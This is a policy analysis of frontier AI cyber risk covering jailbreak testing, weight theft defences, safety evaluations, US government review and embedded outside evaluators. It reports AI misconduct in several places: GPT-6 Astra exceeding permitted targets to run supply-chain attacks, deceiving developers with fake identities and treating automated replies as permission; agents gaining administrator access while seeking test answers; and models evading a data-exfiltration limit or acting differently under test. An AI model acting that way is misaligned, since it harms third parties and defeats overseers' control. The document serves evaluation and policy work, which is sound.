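The jailbreak rates probably overstate Astra's advantage, because attacker programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. They also leave out the filters around the model, which should catch some of the attacks that work on the model alone. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got it to help with exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anybody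 uses them at scale.

### What defenders lose

Many security professionals find that frontier models often refuse their requests, Axios reported in August. The clearest loss is proof-of-concept exploits, which the public version of Astra will almost never write. A company may have hundreds of known flaws, and working exploits show which ones an attacker could really use and which to fix first.

Before the launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's early data, the filters on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. That figure is an average, and some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions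 to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have noticed the filters far more often than an accountant. The filters on Fable 5.1 trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more often than Opus 5's.

Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, and it may do so for a large security company. It is less helpful to a volunteer who maintains widely used software and has no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI accepts individuals, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The remaining problem is delay, since defenders can't use the tool while they wait for approval.

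### How long the protection lasts

The restrictions are harder to justify because their benefit is temporary. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long the benefit lasts by testing when open-weight models catch up with private ones. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program functions. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best private models from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has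 fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The result also doesn't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

The gap gives a simple estimate of how much a delay shortens a control's protection. If an open-weight model catches up G months after a private model's release, and a control on the private model starts working d months after release, the control protects for G − d months, or not at all if d is larger than G.

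| When the control starts working | Protection if the gap is 4 months | Protection if the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 month late | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months late | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months late | None | 1 month |

A control that arrives three months late loses between 43 and 75 percent of the protection it would have provided. With the 2025 gap, the same delay would have left 3 to 7 months of protection, so a delay now loses a larger share. A developer can avoid the delay by holding the model back until the control is ready, as OpenAI did with Astra for several weeks.

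This sum treats every month as equally valuable, which is unrealistic. The gap is mainly useful as time for defenders with early access to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. Those fixes last long after the gap closes, but if nobody uses the time, the restriction only postpones the attacks. Months without the restriction can also cause lasting harm, because an attacker who finds an exploit in that time still has it after the restriction starts.

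The calculation also assumes that the control stops all misuse. If it stops only 80 percent, a control that is three months late provides the equivalent of 0.8 to 3.2 months of full protection. A late control is still worth finishing if it works on new models without much rebuilding, because it can then protect the next model from the day of release.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes an AISI official's similar estimate of five to seven months. But AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that catching up may take longer. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American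 models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not block exploit development. AISI's result also covers only cybersecurity, not biological weapons.

Other developers can shorten the gap by training their own models on a private model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and Fable 5 has a filter that passes suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. Distillation gradually copies some of a model's abilities, while theft of the weights copies all of them at once.

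### What a developer can do against theft in weeks

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent. Theft of the newest models, including those still in internal use, therefore does the most damage, and developers should protect these models first.

A thief could steal a model's weights through any person or program that can read them. The developer can start by removing that access from everyone who doesn't need it. Many researchers can work through an internal service that returns the model's answers without exposing the weight files. The developer then has far fewer people to monitor, though an insider whose job requires full access could still steal the weights.

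The remaining staff can log in with hardware keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. A company can buy and hand out a few hundred in weeks. The keys do not help if the thief already controls a computer where an employee has logged in.

Limits on outbound data protect model weights well because the files are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the developer caps unexplained outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, copying it over the network would take 100 days. The model's written answers are tiny by comparison, so the cap need not affect customers. But the programs that enforce such limits can have flaws. OpenAI tested Astra against three such programs, modelled on ones in its internal systems, and Astra got past one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this layer alone.

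The last basic control is a logging system, which should record every attempt to read or copy the weights. When the pattern is unusual, it should alert a person authorised to block the transfer immediately.

These steps are quick for security work. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) and tightened access to them between discovering the Hugging Face breach in late July and releasing Astra on September 3. Securing a whole company takes longer, as Anthropic's spring effort showed. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and a skilled enough attacker can try to steal them then.

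### Protection against a determined state

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on how strong an attacker a developer can withstand. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A state with a strong intelligence service can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and spend years on one target. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack.

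The highest level, SL5, is meant to plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for this level, with 43 controls and a target of meeting them by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) adds that a developer has to secure its supply chain and guard against insiders while staying productive and competitive.

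SL5 would therefore take much longer than six months to reach, even if work started today. That is a reason to start now, since every month of delay postpones completion. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it and warns that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers as well. If he is right, the basic measures will protect against fewer attackers over time.

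Even SL5 would not protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models and finds 44 ways to attack it. A developer can keep weights in a few places, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state that steals the know-how still has to train its own model, so the theft narrows the gap with the developer but does not close it immediately.

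It is hard to tell how well the leading developers are protected today. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes access controls, limits on outgoing data, a programme against insider threats and special alarms for attempts to copy weights, but does not claim to meet a particular RAND level. The July breach gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's protection, because agents gained administrator access there while only looking for test answers. Anthropic cited better protection of the weights as one reason for delaying its next training run, which suggests that it did not consider its existing protection good enough for that model.

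Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in November 2026 that the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies, though he cited no specific theft. He expects members of both parties to support a law that makes companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. The effect of such a law would depend heavily on the level of security it required. If it required SL5, it could halt frontier training until 2028 or later, based on the standard's own timetable. If it required only restricted access, hardware keys, outbound limits and logs, developers could comply within months, but the most capable states would still have a realistic chance of stealing weights.

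## Safety tests before a model is used

A developer should decide which functions to restrict, and how well to guard the weights, based on what the model can do. Developers and governments learn this mainly by testing the model. They can repeat an existing test on a new model within days, but a good new test can take months to build, and some questions take even longer to answer.

### From a harm to a decision

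A dangerous-capability test starts with a specific harm, such as an attacker taking over a company's network and stealing its research. AISI built Zero Energy to test for this harm and published the first results on December 1, 2026.

The testers then turn the harm into a task with a clear finish. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, without a login. To succeed, it must recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. AISI planted no route in, so the model has to find one.

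The next step is elicitation, or drawing out the model's full ability. A model that refuses the task or runs out of time can look weaker than it is. AISI therefore switched off the models' safeguards and allowed long runs, with a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result may still be too low, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have raised it. AISI also kept the internet off. In its July tests it had left the internet on so that agents could download tools, as OpenAI explains, and the unsanctioned actions against outsiders followed. Trying to measure a model's full ability can therefore make the test more dangerous.

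A model's score in Zero Energy is the share of runs in which it finishes the task. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the attacker because the network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

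A threshold links the score to a decision. The developer should set it before seeing the score, or it could choose a threshold that the model passes. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its Critical threshold after the model built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a certain file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. Under OpenAI's rules, the model then needed safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions, during development and before release.

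AISI cannot impose a decision like this. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the Zero Energy results came out. The official response was mainly advice to possible victims. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

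AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Repeating the test is much cheaper than building it. A median successful run cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost about $2,000. But testers can't use a test that the best models always pass to tell which of them is stronger, so they also include tasks that are still too hard. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, but most of the Medium and Hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any Elite challenges.

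### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

Zero Energy measures only what a model can do when it is told to attack. Testers need other methods to find out what the model does without that instruction, and whether its filters stop a user who gives it.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Filters during the test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do at full effort | Off | Zero Energy |
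| Behaviour | Whether the model takes harmful steps nobody asked for | On or off | AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra |
| Safeguards | Whether a determined user can get forbidden help | On | The search for jailbreaks in Fable 5 |

For the September test, AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The model had a security task with a limited set of permitted targets. In 29.2 percent of runs, it went outside that set and completed a supply-chain attack, which involves inserting malicious code into software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a rate of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 completed no such attack.

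Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the result.

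OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, so the 29.2 percent is not an estimate for ordinary customers. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite ranking, with Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in OpenAI's own tests of realistic browsing and office work. Both results can be right, since a model may be careful with a customer's files and reckless in a hacking exercise. A behaviour test is therefore reliable only for settings close to the one it used. AISI finds records of past incidents valuable for assessing behaviour, but it regards searching for failures unseen in earlier models as an unsolved problem.

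### Before internal use and before release

Tests run just before release come too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Before internal use, the most urgent tests are those of behaviour and containment, because the model may get access to code, computing power and research on its successor. Tests of customer-facing filters can wait until shortly before release.

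AISI has developed simulations of how AI companies use models internally. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how AISI examines the behaviour of models that help these companies with safety work. A model that deliberately did this work badly could make later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to detect.

Outsiders usually learn about internal models late. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included an unreleased model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report covered events only up to July 15, and that a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier now seems long.

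A developer could run a few days of behaviour tests before first using a model internally, and the full set before release. The short set would slow research slightly. It would also have to be repeatable, because a model that was safe with one set of tools may not be safe with new ones.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails in some dangerous way with probability p each time somebody uses it. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

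(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5 percent. The approximation is close once n reaches about 30.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
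| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A developer that reports 300 test runs without a failure has not ruled out 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. At ChatGPT's scale, even a very low failure rate could affect many people.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so the same formula puts its true success rate at 78 percent or more, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-5.5 had a clean record in the September test, but if AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the percentages for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, that record would still be consistent with a true rate of about 6 percent. In that case, GPT-5.5 might be no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

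Testers can afford to ask a model short questions thousands of times, but not to run long agent tasks that often. At $168 a run, 300 runs of a test like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, and 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. AISI has published a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. This saves runs, but a small number of runs without a failure still can't prove that the failure is rare.

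The formula also assumes that each run is an independent, random sample of real use, which is rarely true of safety tests. Testers often repeat the same few tasks, so 300 runs may be 30 tasks run ten times each. If the model handles a given task safely for the same reason each time, the evidence is closer to 30 independent runs than to 300.

A larger problem is that the test may not cover all real use. Suppose the 300 clean runs resemble 90 percent of real use, and the other 10 percent involves situations nobody tested. The test gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate for the tested part, but no bound for the rest. If the model always fails in the untested situations, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9 percent, while the developer would report 1 percent.

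The bound is even weaker against attackers because they don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying until something works, and can then reuse or share it. For misuse, the hours skilled people spent trying to break the safeguards are often more informative than the number of clean runs.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In a research paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. Kumari describes one of the paper's examples in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and gradually turns the conversation into preparation for a romance scam. Each question may look harmless, but together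 they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

The paper also argues against scoring models by their refusal rate. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score, even though a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

It recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. If 1 percent of a model's replies are inappropriate, and the failures are independent, about 18 percent of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one. So a model could pass 300 single-prompt tests and still have a high failure rate in long conversations.

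Cisco, which sells security products, measured the effect of an attacker who adapts to the model's answers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in Cisco's tests of 15 models, attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 percent of the time with single prompts and between 8 and 88 percent over several turns.

More turns do not always make a model less safe. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn formats for eight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often over several turns and four refusing more often in a single turn. The comparison is rough because the formats also differed in their prompts and tools. The results probably differ from Cisco's because an agent working through a long task doesn't have a user trying new ways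 to persuade it. Single prompts may be adequate for some agent tests, but they are a poor way to test how a model responds to a persistent attacker.

Developers can adopt most of Anthropic's advice within months, since models that can play the user already exist. Anthropic had already used single-turn, multi-turn and ambiguous requests together. Scoring is the weak point, because people can't read thousands of long conversations, and the paper warns that an AI judge may miss harmful information or approve an answer because it includes a warning. Having human experts check a sample would show how often the judge is wrong.

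### Questions that take more than a few months

A developer can find out in days whether a model answers difficult questions about viruses. Testing whether those answers help a beginner do the laboratory work takes human participants, because the work also requires practical skill. A randomised trial tested this with 153 novices from June to August 2025, and the results were published in February 2026. There was no significant difference in how many people completed the full set of tasks between those using AI and those using the internet alone.

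A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed without AI and 20 percent succeed with it. Researchers would need about 400 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would have to recruit all of them and supervise them in a laboratory, and they couldn't make the cells grow faster to meet a model's launch date.

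The trial's results were published about eight months after it started. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the most capable model would change roughly five times in that period. The results are valuable evidence about models from mid-2025, but they can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. A developer has to decide how to release a new model without trial results for it, and can keep strict biology filters until a trial gives reason to relax them. Trials should still start now, because they show how well the quick tests predict what people can actually do.

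### The voluntary 30-day review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that brought the federal government into testing AI models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

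A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get early access, so the government's period may end some time before public release. The developer does not have to wait the full 30 days or hold the model back if testing is unfinished, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

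Developers can decline to give access, but they cannot stop the NSA from assessing their models. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the agency may not tell them the result. The order explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Amodei, by contrast, wants the government to have the legal power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The review can be set up quickly because it needs no new law, but it covers only cyber capability, not biological weapons or loss of control. It also has no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards. This would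 take extra time, though less than creating a new body.

The government has been less restrained than the order suggests. By July 2026 it had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* finds that the tests had little influence on the decision. The process lacked its last step, an agreed threshold connecting test results to the government's actions.

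### How much CAISI can test

CAISI has the access it needs to do useful work. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments.

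The US centre, CAISI, has much less money and authority than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes part of a loan, and it reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. In April the government dismissed CAISI's new director within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned a few months later, and in November the centre still had only an acting head. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

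CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders cannot check its methods or learn what it found. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither developers nor other parts of the government have to act on CAISI's findings.

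Congress could provide more funding, but probably not quickly. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and establish it in law. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. More money would not immediately solve the staffing problem, because AI companies also try to hire the people who can design these tests.

### When the deadline arrives first

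OpenAI proposed a stronger system in June 2026. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises this deadline in OpenAI's proposal. Khan argues that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because an overloaded agency would let models through untested. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. A developer under the executive order is equally free to release a model before the government has finished testing it.

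If all five models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in mid-November 2026 had needed a 30-day test, CAISI would have had to do most of the testing in parallel. Requiring a full test only for the most capable models would reduce the load, and so would a shorter test for small updates.

A reasonable argument for a deadline is that, without one, an understaffed or politically directed agency could indefinitely keep a model from everyone, including defenders. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids giving one government office the power of a censor. A fixed extension of perhaps 30 days would address both concerns if the agency had to publish its reasons and could extend only once. The model would still be released untested if CAISI had no staff to test it.

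Khan also notes that the field has no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A law could therefore require these tests long before anyone knows how to run them. Cyber tests are further along, and CAISI already has agreements with the main developers. Those developers could promise within weeks to wait for CAISI's cyber results, with one extension of fixed length, while Congress debates whether to require them to.

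## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to some of its models, records and staff. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI, by contrast, mostly examine models that developers give them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let embedded evaluators in. A company can start within weeks because it needs only a willing evaluator and a contract, but the contract's terms largely determine what the evaluator can find out and tell the public.

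### What an evaluator can see from inside

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. These tests miss harm during internal use, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded work. But the Hugging Face breach supports the conclusion, since no test of a finished model would have revealed how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts.

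An evaluator inside the company can compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training to find out when it started to misbehave and whether the training rewarded the misbehaviour. Records of internal use show what the model did when nobody was formally testing it. Staff can tell the evaluator about problems that were never written up.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, computing use and the performance of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times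 when METR includes models from other developers. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. These numbers are uncertain, but outsiders previously had to rely almost entirely on the companies for such estimates.

### The terms that matter most

Evaluators may investigate only the questions within an assessment's scope. When METR and Redwood staff studied the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was writing its own report. METR (2026) notes that the investigators did not see that report before publication, and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. Readers could easily have assumed that the investigators had checked OpenAI's report too.

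A short stay limits even a broad investigation. OpenAI at first gave the same investigators only two days on site and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident.

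Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025). The newer agreements are better because they let the company remove confidential information while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions.

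METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to list which important evidence they could and could not discuss. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government body or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules, who could check METR's reasoning without giving anything to a competitor.

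An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient if it wants another contract. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back.

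The contract should also settle what happens after a bad finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in the August report was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this partly unfavourable finding, so its right to publish had some practical value, but it could not make Anthropic act on it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

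### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

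| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
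| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed plan. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the people or systems that control them.
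2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody noticed a problem. Apollo can examine code, training data, rewards and saved versions of the models, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, risky for security or commercially valuable, but it has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

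Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, if the two agree on the assessment's scope.

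Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed conditions for its work inside OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, without payment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review transcripts from training and tests, and they can query a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

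The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in such a model, the committee would hear about it, but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

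Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Its work may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence about OpenAI.

The agreements came quickly, and the programme should produce some findings within the six-month limit, but probably not all of them. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January 2027, four months after Altman's pledge. Even if Apollo's team had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until March 16, just over six months after the pledge.

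### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Critics accept that the assessments are useful but argue that they fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects to their narrow scope. She also points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who sees only formal documents may miss a warning that an engineer sent to a colleague.

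Apollo's rules on contact with staff may discourage people from coming forward. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee who thinks the company is hiding something therefore can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, reportedly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious.

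One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He thinks Altman overpromised and that OpenAI now wants to retreat quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside assessors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Both have reason to be unhappy with OpenAI, and Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, belongs to an organisation that is suing the company over copyright. But Transluce agrees with them on the central fact, stating that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

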